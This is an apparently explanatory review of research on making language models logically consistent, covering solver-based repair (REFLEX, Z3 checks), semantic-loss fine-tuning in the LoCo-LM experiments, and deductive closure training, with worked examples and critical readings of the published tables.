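*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that takes its rules from the language model itself. Given a multiple-choice question, REFLEX turns each option into a statement and prompts the model for premises that would together prove it. It then prompts the model to judge whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the statement. It repeats these steps for each premise, down to a fixed depth. It also adds the negation of every statement and applies the negation rule to each pair.

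This produces a graph with over 350 nodes per question on average. A MaxSAT solver finds the lowest-penalty way to reconcile them, which can mean rejecting a bad rule instead of changing an answer. REFLEX deletes the rules that its final answers still break, so the graph it shows the user is always consistent.

| Test set | Self-consistency before (%) | After (%) | Accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
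|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Contradictions fell sharply, but accuracy hardly changed. In BeliefBank, by contrast, handwritten rules brought in knowledge from outside the model, and F1 rose by 16 points. A model's own rules may well add less new information, but the comparison is only suggestive because the questions and models also differ.

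One of the printed failures is a real version of the feathers example. The question asks which kind of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, and the intended answer is mountain glaciers. The model correctly rejected river deltas, but it also assigned high confidence to two false statements, that a river delta is a reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. Together these imply that a river delta could always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the model's correct answer to match them.

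Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. About 30% involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct, and about another 30% lacked an important rule, such as one stating that a person with two lungs can survive losing one. About 10% involved bad rules. One such rule was that if some people don't mind keeping still for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind going an hour without breathing.

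### Agreement within one call

If the rules are absolute and can all hold together, a solver that runs to completion returns answers that satisfy every one of them. If breaking a rule only adds a penalty, the solver guarantees only that no other set of answers has a lower total penalty. Either guarantee covers only the rules and answers in that call to the solver. Calanzone and colleagues point out that the same fact can be judged differently in different calls.

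In the daffodil example, the solver changes the answer about mortality from "no" to "yes" when both questions are in the batch. If someone later asks only whether a daffodil is mortal, the model outputs "no" again because its parameters haven't changed, and the solver has no conflicting answer to prompt a correction.

Storing a model's past answers helps correct its mistakes. Kassner and colleagues keep the answers in a permanent memory and rerun the solver over all of them after each batch. They can also add relevant old answers to the prompt for a new question. Macaw-Large said that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. These reminders alone raised F1 from 69.3% to 79.5%. But they can also spread errors. When the prompt contained the false answer that a poodle is not a mammal, the model stopped agreeing that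 a poodle is a dog. And because the solver may revise anything in the memory, a user can still get an answer that contradicts an earlier one.

### Solver checks in 2026

Two papers from 2026 apply solvers to newer models. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, report the larger effect. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, checking and repairing answers raised the share of consistent answer sets from 56% to 94%, and accuracy from 80% to 85%. However, the paper describes its data inconsistently. According to one passage, a solver verified every label, but according to another, it verified only a sample of 50 cases. The results of a manual check of 100 cases add up to 160. The figures need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

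Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, describes a test on conversations in more detail. Its 816 problems are logic puzzles, schedules and seating plans. Each lasts four to ten turns, and every turn adds one to three requirements, such as "Bob can't be on Tuesday". The model must produce a complete plan after each turn. An extraction step copies new requirements into a running list, and a solver called Z3 checks whether the list can be satisfied and whether the plan satisfies it. If either check fails, the model gets up to two more attempts, with a note about what went wrong. If the list is contradictory, the note includes a minimal set of conflicting requirements.

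| Model | Best accuracy without repair (%) | With repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4 | 38.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.7 | 68.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0 | 62.7 |

In 98 to 100% of the remaining errors, the list was satisfiable but the plan violated it. Kawada calls this "drift" and concludes that after repair the models rarely contradict themselves but still forget what they have agreed to. That wording is a little misleading, because a plan that puts Bob on Tuesday does contradict the rule set, in the sense used since the first section. Contradictory lists were also bound to be rare. The benchmark only includes requirements that Z3 can satisfy together, so a list can become contradictory only if the extraction step makes a mistake.

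For the same reason, the solver's explanations of clashes can't account for much of the improvement. With gpt-oss-20b, the check for a contradictory list failed only twice in the whole run, yet accuracy rose by 15 points. Nearly all of the gain must come from checking the plan and asking again, and the methods it was compared with had no second attempt.

Asking the model again often fails, too. When the check found that a plan broke the list, the repaired plan was right only 4.0% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 33.3% for gpt-oss-20b. Even with repair, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% on the first turn of a conversation to 40% on the tenth. ConCoRD avoids this difficulty because the solver chooses the final answers, whereas here the model has to rewrite the plan itself. Z3 can generate a plan that satisfies any satisfiable list of this kind, so returning Z3's plan directly should remove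 drift and leave only the mistakes in the list, though Kawada doesn't test this.

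## A penalty built from logic: the LoCo-LM experiments

A solver corrects the answers in one batch but leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model gives its old answer again when asked the question alone. Calanzone and colleagues instead turn each rule into a penalty, fine-tune the model to reduce the penalty, and then use the model without a solver. They call the trained models LoCo-LMs, short for logically consistent language models. Their experiments test fairly directly whether training on a fixed set of facts and rules reduces contradictions.

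### From permitted answers to a penalty

Take a rule $\alpha$ that links several statements, and let $z$ be one way of labelling all of them true or false. The model gives statement $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being true. If the answers are independent (an assumption that a later section examines), the probability of a whole labelling is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Adding up the labellings that satisfy the rule gives the probability that the model obeys it:

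$$\Pr(\alpha)=\sum_{z\,\models\,\alpha}\;\;\prod_{i:\,z_i=\text{true}}p_i\;\prod_{i:\,z_i=\text{false}}(1-p_i)$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". The semantic loss is $-\ln\Pr(\alpha)$. It is 0 when the model puts all its probability on permitted labellings, and it grows without limit as the total probability of those labellings approaches 0. The loss changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, so gradient-based training can reduce it. A MaxSAT solver's output jumps from one set of labels to another, so it doesn't provide such a gradient.

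For the daffodil beliefs in the first section, this probability is 0.46, so the loss is 0.78. There are two obvious ways to lower the loss.

| | Flower | Mortal | Probability of obeying the rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Raise "mortal" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Lower "flower" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A model gets a slightly lower loss by denying that a daffodil is a flower than by learning that a daffodil is mortal. Training on the rule alone can therefore reward the model for rejecting a true statement.

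Training might still make the better correction, which is to raise the probability of "mortal". At the starting point, the gradient of the loss pushes the log-odds of "mortal" up four times as hard as it pushes the log-odds of "flower" down. But this happens only because the model is confident about "flower". If the two statements were "a daffodil is a bird" (0.9) and "a daffodil has feathers" (0.4), training on the same loss would teach the model that daffodils have feathers. The solver in the previous section produced the same error for the same reason.

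### Fixing the antecedent

Calanzone and colleagues add the known fact to the rule so that the model can no longer reduce the loss by denying that a daffodil is a flower. The condition becomes "a daffodil is a flower, and if it is a flower then it is mortal". Only one of the four pairs of truth values satisfies it, with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the loss starts at −ln 0.36 = 1.02. Raising the probability of "mortal" to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.21, while lowering the probability of "flower" to 0.1 raises it to 3.22.

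The new loss is also the sum of two terms, −ln 0.36 = −ln 0.9 − ln 0.4, which are the ordinary fine-tuning losses for "flower: true" and "mortal: true". So when the antecedent is true, the logical penalty is ordinary training with one extra label, supplied by the rule. Calanzone and colleagues similarly describe this case as a special kind of cross-entropy (the usual fine-tuning loss). When the fact base lists the antecedent as false, the consequent may be either true or false, and the loss trains only the antecedent.

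The experiments also use the negation rule and a rule that combines all the others. For the daffodil, the combined rule covers the sentences "is a flower", "is not a flower", "is mortal" and "is not mortal". When the antecedent, "is a flower", is fixed as true, the only permitted labels are true, false, true and false, in that order.

These rules differ considerably in how much they restrict the possible labellings. Richardson and colleagues, who use the same satisfaction probability to evaluate models, measure this restriction in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of labellings that a rule permits.

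| Rule | Labellings permitted | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Implication alone | 3 of 4 | 0.4 |
| Negation alone | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| Implication, antecedent fixed as true | 1 of 4 | 2 |
| All rules, antecedent fixed as true | 1 of 16 | 4 |

They show that this quantity also appears in the gradient of the loss, so it matters for training as well as measurement. Suppose a model gives each daffodil statement a probability of 0.5. Measured by the slope of the loss with respect to each probability, the version with a fixed antecedent pushes "mortal" up three times as hard as the bare implication does. The bare implication also pushes "flower" down as hard as it pushes "mortal" up.

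### Rewriting a rule, and adding up long ones

Li, Gupta and colleagues had already trained models with logical penalties in 2019, using fuzzy logic, which replaces "and", "or" and "if" with arithmetic on degrees of truth. As Calanzone and colleagues point out, fuzzy penalties depend on how the rule is written. In Li, Gupta and colleagues' version, the penalty for "if A then B" is ln(a/b) whenever the belief a exceeds the belief b. For the daffodil this is ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81. Rewriting the rule as "if not B then not A" changes the penalty to ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79, although the two forms are logically equivalent. The semantic loss is 0.78 for both, because both allow the same three pairs of truth values.

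This advantage applies to rewriting the formula but not to rewording the questions, a limit that matters a great deal in the results. The calculation takes the probability of "not mortal" to be one minus that of "mortal", or 0.6. If someone asks whether a daffodil is not mortal, the model gets a different prompt and may return any probability.

Another practical problem is that the sum over labellings doubles in length with every added statement, and computing it is intractable for some formulas. Calanzone and colleagues therefore use a compiler that converts each rule into a *circuit*, a network of additions and multiplications that gives the same total. Their example has two rules, that if an albatross is a bird it is an animal, and that if it breathes it is an animal. Five of the eight labellings obey both. The circuit splits them into two branches:

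- If "animal" is true, the other two statements can have any labels. This branch contributes $p_{\text{animal}}$.
- If "animal" is false, the other two must be false as well. This branch contributes $(1-p_{\text{animal}})(1-p_{\text{bird}})(1-p_{\text{breathes}})$.

The two branches can't both be true, so adding their probabilities doesn't count any case twice. Each factor in a branch concerns a different statement, so multiplying them is valid under the independence assumption. With beliefs of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 for animal, bird and breathes, the total is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.706. If 20 properties each implied "animal", there would be over two million labellings, but the circuit would still have only two branches, one of them with 21 factors.

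Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but some formulas have no small circuit. On BeliefBank, compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds. The compiler isn't really necessary there, because the rules link at most four sentences and so have at most 16 labellings. It would be needed for longer rules, but the training runs don't include any.

### Macaw, trained on seven subjects

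The first experiment uses Macaw-Large, one of the models Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on. Calanzone and colleagues trained it on 1,072 BeliefBank facts about seven subjects (an albatross, a computer, an ant, an adder, an ape, a cypress and a daffodil) and tested it on the 12,636 facts about 85 other subjects. The rule set has 2,224 templates, which equals the combined number of implications and exclusions in BeliefBank. Applying the templates to the seven training subjects produced 14,005 specific rules.

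The LoCo-LM experiments divided the training facts into 796 that serve as the antecedent of some rule and 276 that appear only as consequents. In the main test, the model got labels only for the antecedents and had to infer the consequents from the rules. Other runs used a random share of all the facts. In the table, "ordinary" means standard fine-tuning on labelled facts, and the fact counts for the random shares are calculated from the percentages.

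| Labelled facts | Training | F1, antecedents | F1, consequents | F1, all | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None | ConCoRD | | | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 796 antecedents | Ordinary | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 796 antecedents | Semantic loss | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5% (about 54) | Ordinary | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 5% (about 54) | Semantic loss | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
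| 10% (about 107) | Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 10% (about 107) | Semantic loss | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 75% (about 804) | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 75% (about 804) | Semantic loss | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With only the antecedents labelled, the semantic loss produced a far better model than ordinary training, and the improvement carried over to subjects not seen in training. The ordinary model collapsed, as described in the first section, because it had too few "true" labels. The table suggests that the choice of facts caused much of this shortage. Ordinary training reached an F1 of 0.97 with about 804 random facts, but only 0.03 with nearly the same number of antecedents. The F1 scores imply that most of the true facts, perhaps five sixths, are in the consequents-only group. Without this group, the ordinary model had almost only "false" labels to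 learn from. The semantic loss restored the missing "true" labels, because the rules imply them.

The gap between 0.03 and 0.96 is good evidence that rules can replace missing labels, but weaker evidence that the logical form of the penalty matters. A stricter comparison, which Calanzone and colleagues did not run, would first use the rules to derive labeled consequences from the 796 facts, then fine-tune in the ordinary way. The results would probably be close to those of the penalty, given how the loss splits when the antecedent is true. The methods they did compare may also have received different amounts of training, since a pass over 14,005 rules contains about 18 times as many examples as a pass over 796 facts.

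The advantage shrinks quickly as the model gets more labels from both groups. With 5% of the facts, the semantic loss was ahead on every score, though its F1 of 0.81 only equalled that of the untrained model. With 10%, it was 0.03 ahead on self-consistency and 0.02 behind on F1. With 75%, self-consistency was equal and F1 was again 0.02 lower. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, which reports an earlier version of the experiment, explains that an ordinary model with this many facts can "cheat" by learning the consequents directly. This is only cheating if the aim is to test deduction, and a developer who has the labels could train on them.

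### The comparison with ConCoRD

The LoCo version of Macaw beat ConCoRD by 0.05 on F1 and 0.08 on self-consistency, but the two methods had different information. The LoCo model learned from 796 labelled facts and from the same rule templates later used to score it. ConCoRD had only its classifier's guesses about the rules, and Mitchell and colleagues used labelled facts only to tune its settings. With BeliefBank's handwritten rules, ConCoRD's solver still scored below the LoCo model on both measures. This comparison is fairer, but the solver still had no labelled facts to constrain its answers.

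The trained model is also faster to use. It answered all the BeliefBank questions in 2,405 seconds, against 3,669 for ConCoRD. An earlier version of the paper, *Logically Consistent Language Models* (2024), gives the training time as 2,124 seconds. On these figures, ConCoRD takes less time for a single run through the questions, but the trained model takes less for two or more, even counting training. The two methods can be combined, and Calanzone and colleagues suggest that adding a solver to a trained model would improve consistency further, but they don't report testing this.

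### Llama, trained on one rule type or all of them

The second experiment tests whether training on one kind of rule helps with the others. It uses Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter relative of Llama-2-70B. To fit the training on one graphics processor, Calanzone and colleagues stored the model's weights at 4-bit precision and trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. They trained separate versions on the negation rule, on implications with the antecedent fixed, and on all the rules together. The scores below are averages over four prompt formats. "Agreement" is agreement with the fact base on implications, as defined in the first section. The last column averages six scores, including two for reverse implication that are not shown in the table.

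| Llama-2-7B | F1 | Agreement | Self-consistency, implications | Self-consistency, negation | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Implication rule | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| All rules | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

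Training on implications made the model almost perfectly accurate and consistent on implications but nearly eliminated its consistency on negation. Training on negation raised the negation score but cut self-consistency on implications from 0.45 to 0.14. Calanzone and colleagues describe most of the transfer between rule types as positive and write that negation training improved every score except self-consistency on implications, but their table shows that F1 also fell, from 0.27 to 0.22.

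Only the version trained on all the rules did well on every measure, though the extra rules lowered its F1 by 0.23 compared with the implication-only version. A developer who never expects negated questions would do better with implications alone. Calanzone and colleagues similarly advise training on the rules that the application needs, and on all of them if in doubt.

The ordinary fine-tuned Llama model is too weak to be much use as a baseline. It was trained on labels from both groups of facts, yet its F1 on the training subjects was only 0.14, half that of the untrained model. Macaw, trained in the ordinary way on three quarters of the same facts, reached 0.97 on them. The Llama run apparently failed to learn its training data, perhaps because of its settings.

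Comparisons with models without this training are more informative. Llama-2-70B, with ten times as many parameters, averaged 0.55, and asking the 7B model to reason step by step raised its average to 0.59. The appendices give both results for only two of the four prompt formats, but the version trained on all the rules averaged 0.77 in each of those two, well above both.

### What produced the 0.01

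A negation score of 0.01 means that the model gave a statement and its denial the same label in 99% of the pairs. The appendices give the score for each prompt format, which shows that the low score can't be due to one bad prompt.

| Self-consistency on negation | true / false | yes / no | correct / incorrect | right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Negation rule | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
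| Implication rule | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All rules | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The appendices don't list the answers to the negated BeliefBank sentences, but they can be inferred from the scores. The implication-trained model had an F1 of 0.98 on plain statements, so it labelled nearly all true facts true and nearly all false facts false. If it had answered "false" to every negated sentence, the pairs built on true facts would have had opposite answers, as the negation rule requires, and its score on that rule would have been well above 0.01. Answering "true" to every negated sentence would have done the same for the pairs built on false facts. If both scores cover the same facts, the model must have answered each negated sentence as if the word "not" were missing. It would have accepted "a daffodil is not a flower" and rejected "a daffodil is not a bird".

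*Logically Consistent Language Models* attributes this version's low score to a lack of training on negated facts. The version was trained only on affirmative sentences, and it could get each of them right by matching a subject to a property and ignoring the rest of the sentence. The published paper instead describes the low score as normal when optimising several objectives, but this version had only one type of rule to optimise, so the earlier explanation seems better.

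The negation-trained version has a different fault. The negation rule on its own contains no facts, so a model can satisfy it by answering "yes" to every plain sentence and "no" to every sentence containing "not". This version seems to have done something like that. It scored 1.00 on negation in the yes/no format, but its F1 was only 0.44. On a separate set of 2,635 plain statements, it answered "yes" to 2,538 and "no" to none. This is another case of trivial consistency, similar to denying the flower to satisfy an implication on its own.

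The training mixed the true/false and yes/no formats, and the other two formats were apparently new to the model at test time. The negation-trained version's scores fell from 0.92 and 1.00 to nearly 0 in the new formats, so it had learned to answer only in the two formats used in training. The scores of the version trained on all the rules fell by only about 0.1 on average.

### Scores for reverse implication

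A model that ignores "not" should break the reverse implication rule almost every time. For example, it would reject "a daffodil is not a mammal", even though this follows from a daffodil not being a vertebrate. As expected, the implication-trained version scored only 0.07 on this rule in the true/false and yes/no formats, but it scored 0.96 in the other two formats, although its negation scores hardly changed.

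The measure itself may be wrong. As printed, the formula takes the rules whose consequent is false in the fact base and counts a violation when the model affirms the denial of the antecedent, even though affirming it is correct. Under this formula, a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score, and the negation-trained version did get 1.00 in two formats where its F1 was 0.00. But the version trained on all the rules scored between 0.72 and 0.92, which only makes sense if the code counts violations correctly. Neither the printed formula nor a corrected one fits all the figures.

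The reverse implication scores therefore deserve little weight, yet they make up a third of the published averages. The negation-trained version still averaged 0.39 in the formats where its F1 was 0.00, almost the same as the untrained model's overall 0.41. The main result doesn't depend on the reverse implication scores. The other four scores average 0.38 for the untrained model, 0.74 for the implication-trained version and 0.78 for the version trained on all the rules.

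### Transfer to ConceptNet

In a harder experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on rules about six broad classes (human, dog, cat, mammal, car and boat) and evaluated it on 432 narrower ones, such as kinds of dog. This tests whether a model applies what it learns about dogs to a particular breed. The facts come from ConceptNet, the database behind BeliefBank.

One of the 1,227 training rules is that if a dog is a mammal, then a dog can be the mother of a puppy. Both halves are true, but the first is not why the second is true. Rules like this work mostly as pairs of facts, and training on them teaches the model about dogs but may not teach it to reason.

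| Llama-2-7B on ConceptNet | F1 | Agreement | Self-consistency, implications | Self-consistency, negation | Reverse implication | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no examples | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Untrained, two examples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Trained on all rules | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72, so knowledge of the broad classes transferred to the narrower ones. Consistency on negation transferred much less well. Its score of 0.42 was higher than the untrained model's, but flipping a coin for every answer would score about 0.5.

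Reverse implication fell from 0.84 to 0.59. This could be real harm, because the trained model has more true beliefs and so more consequences to keep consistent. The drop could also come from the scoring problem, since the untrained model's low F1 and low negation score suggest that it rejected most sentences of both kinds, and the formula as printed would give that behavior a high score.

The choice of prompt matters here too. When Calanzone and colleagues report the yes/no format separately, the untrained model with two examples averages 0.57 instead of 0.33, and the trained model averages 0.66. This puts the trained model ahead by 0.09, compared with 0.32 in the main table. The untrained model is also slightly more consistent on negation in this format, at 0.48 against 0.41.

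### Transfer to chains of reasoning

EntailmentBank's test set contains 302 short proofs in elementary science. In one proof, the first two premises are that melting is a phase change and that the ice melts, so it follows that the ice undergoes a phase change. Adding the premise that phase changes don't alter mass, it follows that the mass of the ice will not change. Calanzone and colleagues tested the BeliefBank-trained models on these proofs without further training, and counted the steps in which a model accepted all the premises but rejected the conclusion.

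The implication-trained version scored 0.98 however deep the proof. The untrained model fell from 0.87 on proofs of depth 1 to 0.63 at depth 5. This looks like excellent transfer to multi-step reasoning, but every statement in the test is true. A model that answers "yes" to everything breaks no rules. The appendices give the answers in this case:

| Answers to 2,635 true statements | yes | no | invalid | true | false | invalid |
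|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,188 | 6 | 1,441 | 615 | 1,742 | 278 |
| Negation rule | 2,538 | 0 | 97 | 940 | 0 | 1,695 |
| Implication rule | 2,557 | 0 | 78 | 2,441 | 194 | 0 |
| All rules | 2,079 | 486 | 70 | 874 | 1,756 | 5 |

In the yes/no format, the implication-trained version never answered "no". It may have recognised that the statements were true, since it told true from false very well on BeliefBank, but the test has no false statements to confirm this. The negation-trained version also scored 0.99 in the yes/no format, almost certainly by saying "yes" regardless of the statement. In the true/false format, it scored between 0.03 and 0.05, and almost two thirds of its answers were invalid.

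The version trained on all the rules scored about 0.69 at every depth, worse than the untrained model on short proofs and slightly better on long ones. The gain on long proofs comes entirely from the yes/no format. In the true/false format, the model labelled two thirds of the true statements false, and from depth 2 onwards it was less consistent than the untrained model. *Logically Consistent Language Models* urges caution about the EntailmentBank results, partly because of this sensitivity to prompts. The published version presents them more confidently.

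### Fluency, similar facts and small models

Training a model to give one-word answers about birds and flowers could damage its ability to write. Calanzone and colleagues check this with *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text (lower is better). In their table, Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rises from 52.3 before this training to 62.2 after training on all the rules (up 19%) and 67.2 after training on implications (up 28%), yet they conclude that training did no harm.

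The earlier version of the paper lists a perplexity of 62.4 for the untrained model without examples and 52.3 with them, so the conclusion depends on which is the right baseline. For the newer Llama-3.1-8B, the table gives 78.22 both before and after training. An exact match to two decimal places is odd and may mean that nobody measured the trained model separately. Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse, with a perplexity of 116.9. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a trained model can still follow instructions or hold a conversation.

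The experiments test only one-word answers. A model that has learned to answer "yes" to "is a daffodil mortal?" may still write a paragraph that implies otherwise. If changing "yes" and "no" to "right" and "wrong" can undo what a model has learned, asking for a paragraph instead of one word might too.

The transfer to new subjects is also less impressive than it looks from the numbers. The 85 test subjects include tulips, peonies and daisies, which are very like a daffodil, and many birds, and the rule templates are the same ones used in training. Calanzone and colleagues suspect that the similarity of the facts explains why training beat the solver. They compared the facts using the model's internal representations and found that 41% of the BeliefBank training facts had a close match in EntailmentBank at a similarity threshold of 0.80, but only 2% at 0.90. They note that these scores may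 not capture the relevant kind of similarity. Relying on similarity is also risky. They hope that a model trained on the fact that an albatross can fly will infer that a cockerel can too, but a cockerel can barely fly.

Finally, the models are small and old. The newest is Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, whose average rose from 0.52 to 0.78 with training on all the rules. This repeats the main result on a second Llama model, but with the same facts, rules and prompts. Models like these have a lot of room to improve because they contradict themselves on more than half of the negation pairs before training. Current reasoning models make far fewer such errors on simple questions, as the tests in the second section showed, so the same training would have fewer to correct.

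## Training on the consequences of known facts

The LoCo-LM experiments did not include a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on consequences derived beforehand from the known facts. Two other experiments use roughly this kind of fine-tuning. They put the logic into the training examples, so they use no semantic loss or other special penalty. In one experiment the model writes the consequences itself, and in the other researchers build them from a database.

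### Why a new fact seldom reaches its consequences

When a developer trains a model on "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the loss doesn't reward the right answer to a related question, such as who Karen's child is. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on sentences like this one. The model correctly answered 95.3% of questions asked in the same direction as the training sentences, and 2.2% of those asked in the reverse direction.

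Models also have difficulty learning consequences that depend on a second fact. In one example from *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a three-sentence story in which an invented man, Adam Jacobson, was born in the U.S. They then asked it for the currency of the country where he was born. The model could already answer 91% of questions like "What is the currency of the U.S.?" Training on the stories raised its score on questions that needed both facts from 8% to only 12%, while putting the story in the prompt raised it to 63%. So the model could usually combine the two facts when one was in the prompt, but rarely when it had to recall both.

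A test can hide this failure if it includes questions whose answer appears word for word in the new fact. On a second data set, Liu and colleagues separated these questions from the rest. Training on the fact raised the score on them from 11.6% to 76.0%, while the score on the other questions fell from 9.2% to 7.8%.

The newest measurement shows the same pattern with real facts. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) updated five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with 283 findings from cancer trials, each comparing two treatments. The table gives the average change after further training on the findings.

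| Question about the new finding | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Original wording | +49 |
| Paraphrase | +36 |
| The two treatments in reverse order | +19 |
| Open-ended comparison | about 0 |
| Treatment recommendation | about 0 |

The models improved by roughly 20 to 50 points when the right evidence was in the prompt, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the zeros. The study covers 12 ways of updating a model but not deductive closure training, so it doesn't show whether training on written-out consequences would close the gap.

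*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is retrieval. Models trained identically on the same new facts can differ in which forms of question they can answer about those facts, depending on the forms they had practised before. If so, a developer could teach a model the forms once and reuse them for later facts. However, the experiments use controlled facts, and the results may differ for natural text.

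Training a model on a new fact changes its answers about connected facts, sometimes for the worse. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that updating one fact turns some correct answers about connected facts into wrong ones, and that the effect is still measurable five links away.

Liu and colleagues train a second network to alter each update so that the model can answer questions about the consequences. This method scored 64% on the Adam Jacobson questions when the network had trained on similar ones, but 18% when both the real-world entities and the relations were new. In a smaller version, training the network on paraphrases instead of consequences cut the score from 57% to 11%, so the consequences apparently have to appear somewhere in the training.

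### How deductive closure training works

The *deductive closure* of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Deductive closure training approximates this by having the model write out a few consequences and then training it on them. The method relies on the fact that models often reason better about text in the prompt than from memory. For example, a model that can't say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may get it right after reading that he lived from 1889 to 1977.

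The method starts from a *seed*, a statement that comes either from a trusted source or from the model. The model gets a prompt asking for statements that the seed implies, and another asking for statements that contradict it. A third prompt makes the model judge each statement separately, which gives a probability that it is true. A search then finds the most probable set of labels in which a true seed makes all its implications true and all its contradictions false:

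$$T^*=\arg\max_{T\ \text{consistent}}\ \prod_j p(t_j\mid r_j)$$

Here $r_j$ is a statement, $t_j$ is its label and $T$ is the set of all labels. Finally, the model is fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, it also learns to answer "false" to the others.

Suppose the model writes the seed "a daffodil is a bird" and gives it probability 0.6. It adds the implication "a daffodil has feathers" (probability 0.1) and the contradiction "a daffodil is a plant" (probability 0.9). There are eight ways to label the three statements true or false.

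| Bird (seed) | Feathers | Plant | Probability | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.054 | no |
| true | true | false | 0.006 | yes |
| true | false | true | 0.486 | no |
| true | false | false | 0.054 | no |
| false | true | true | 0.036 | yes |
| false | true | false | 0.004 | yes |
| false | false | true | 0.324 | yes |
| false | false | false | 0.036 | yes |

The most probable labelling accepts that a daffodil is a bird, but it is inconsistent. The most probable consistent labelling, with a probability of 0.324, rejects both that a daffodil is a bird and that it has feathers, so the model trains on "a daffodil is a plant". This is the calculation that ConCoRD's solver makes, with unbreakable rules.

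The rules constrain the other labels only if the seed is true. If the search rejects the seed, every other statement keeps the label the model already preferred. A wrong implication can therefore make the search reject a true seed. For example, the model might give "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 but wrongly list "a daffodil is red" as a consequence, with a probability of 0.05. Accepting both scores 0.045 and rejecting both scores 0.095, so the search rejects the seed.

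Such mistakes are fairly common. Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 of the generated implications and contradictions by hand and judged 74 valid. In an optional step, the model double-checks each relation. It kept 33 of the 100, of which 27 were valid. This raised the valid share to 82% but discarded 47 valid ones.

If the developer trusts the seed, they fix its label as true. Only one labelling then remains, so no search is needed, but if the seed is wrong, its error passes to everything derived from it. Pres and colleagues describe the method as similar to one round of projection, the third way of enforcing consistency listed in the first section.

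Akyürek and colleagues prove that a model can become more accurate by training on its own text under two conditions. For example, if at least 80% of the seed answers behind a new question are correct, and reading a correct seed multiplies the probability of the right answer to that question by at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 on average, training won't make that answer less likely. The proof leaves out the consistency check and assumes unlimited seeds and training to convergence, so it shows how the method could work but not how much it will help.

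### Results with and without labelled seeds

All the experiments use Llama-2-7B. The first data set, CREAK, consists of true and false claims about people, places and things.

| Seeds | Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prompt with four examples | 71.7 |
| The model's own | Train on seeds only | 80.0 |
| The model's own | Add consequences, no consistency check | 77.5 |
| The model's own | Add consequences, with the check | 83.5 |
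| 20 labelled claims | Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.2 |
| 20 labelled claims | Add consequences | 80.6 |
| Both | Add consequences | 84.9 |

The version without labels scored 12 points higher than the prompt and also beat the version with 20 labelled claims, perhaps because it had far more generated text to learn from (586 statements against 40). But most of the gain appears when the model trains on its seeds alone, without their consequences. Adding the consequences raised the score from 80.0% to 83.5%, which Akyürek and colleagues did not find statistically significant over three runs. The benefit of the consistency check is clearer, since leaving it out lowered the score by 6 points.

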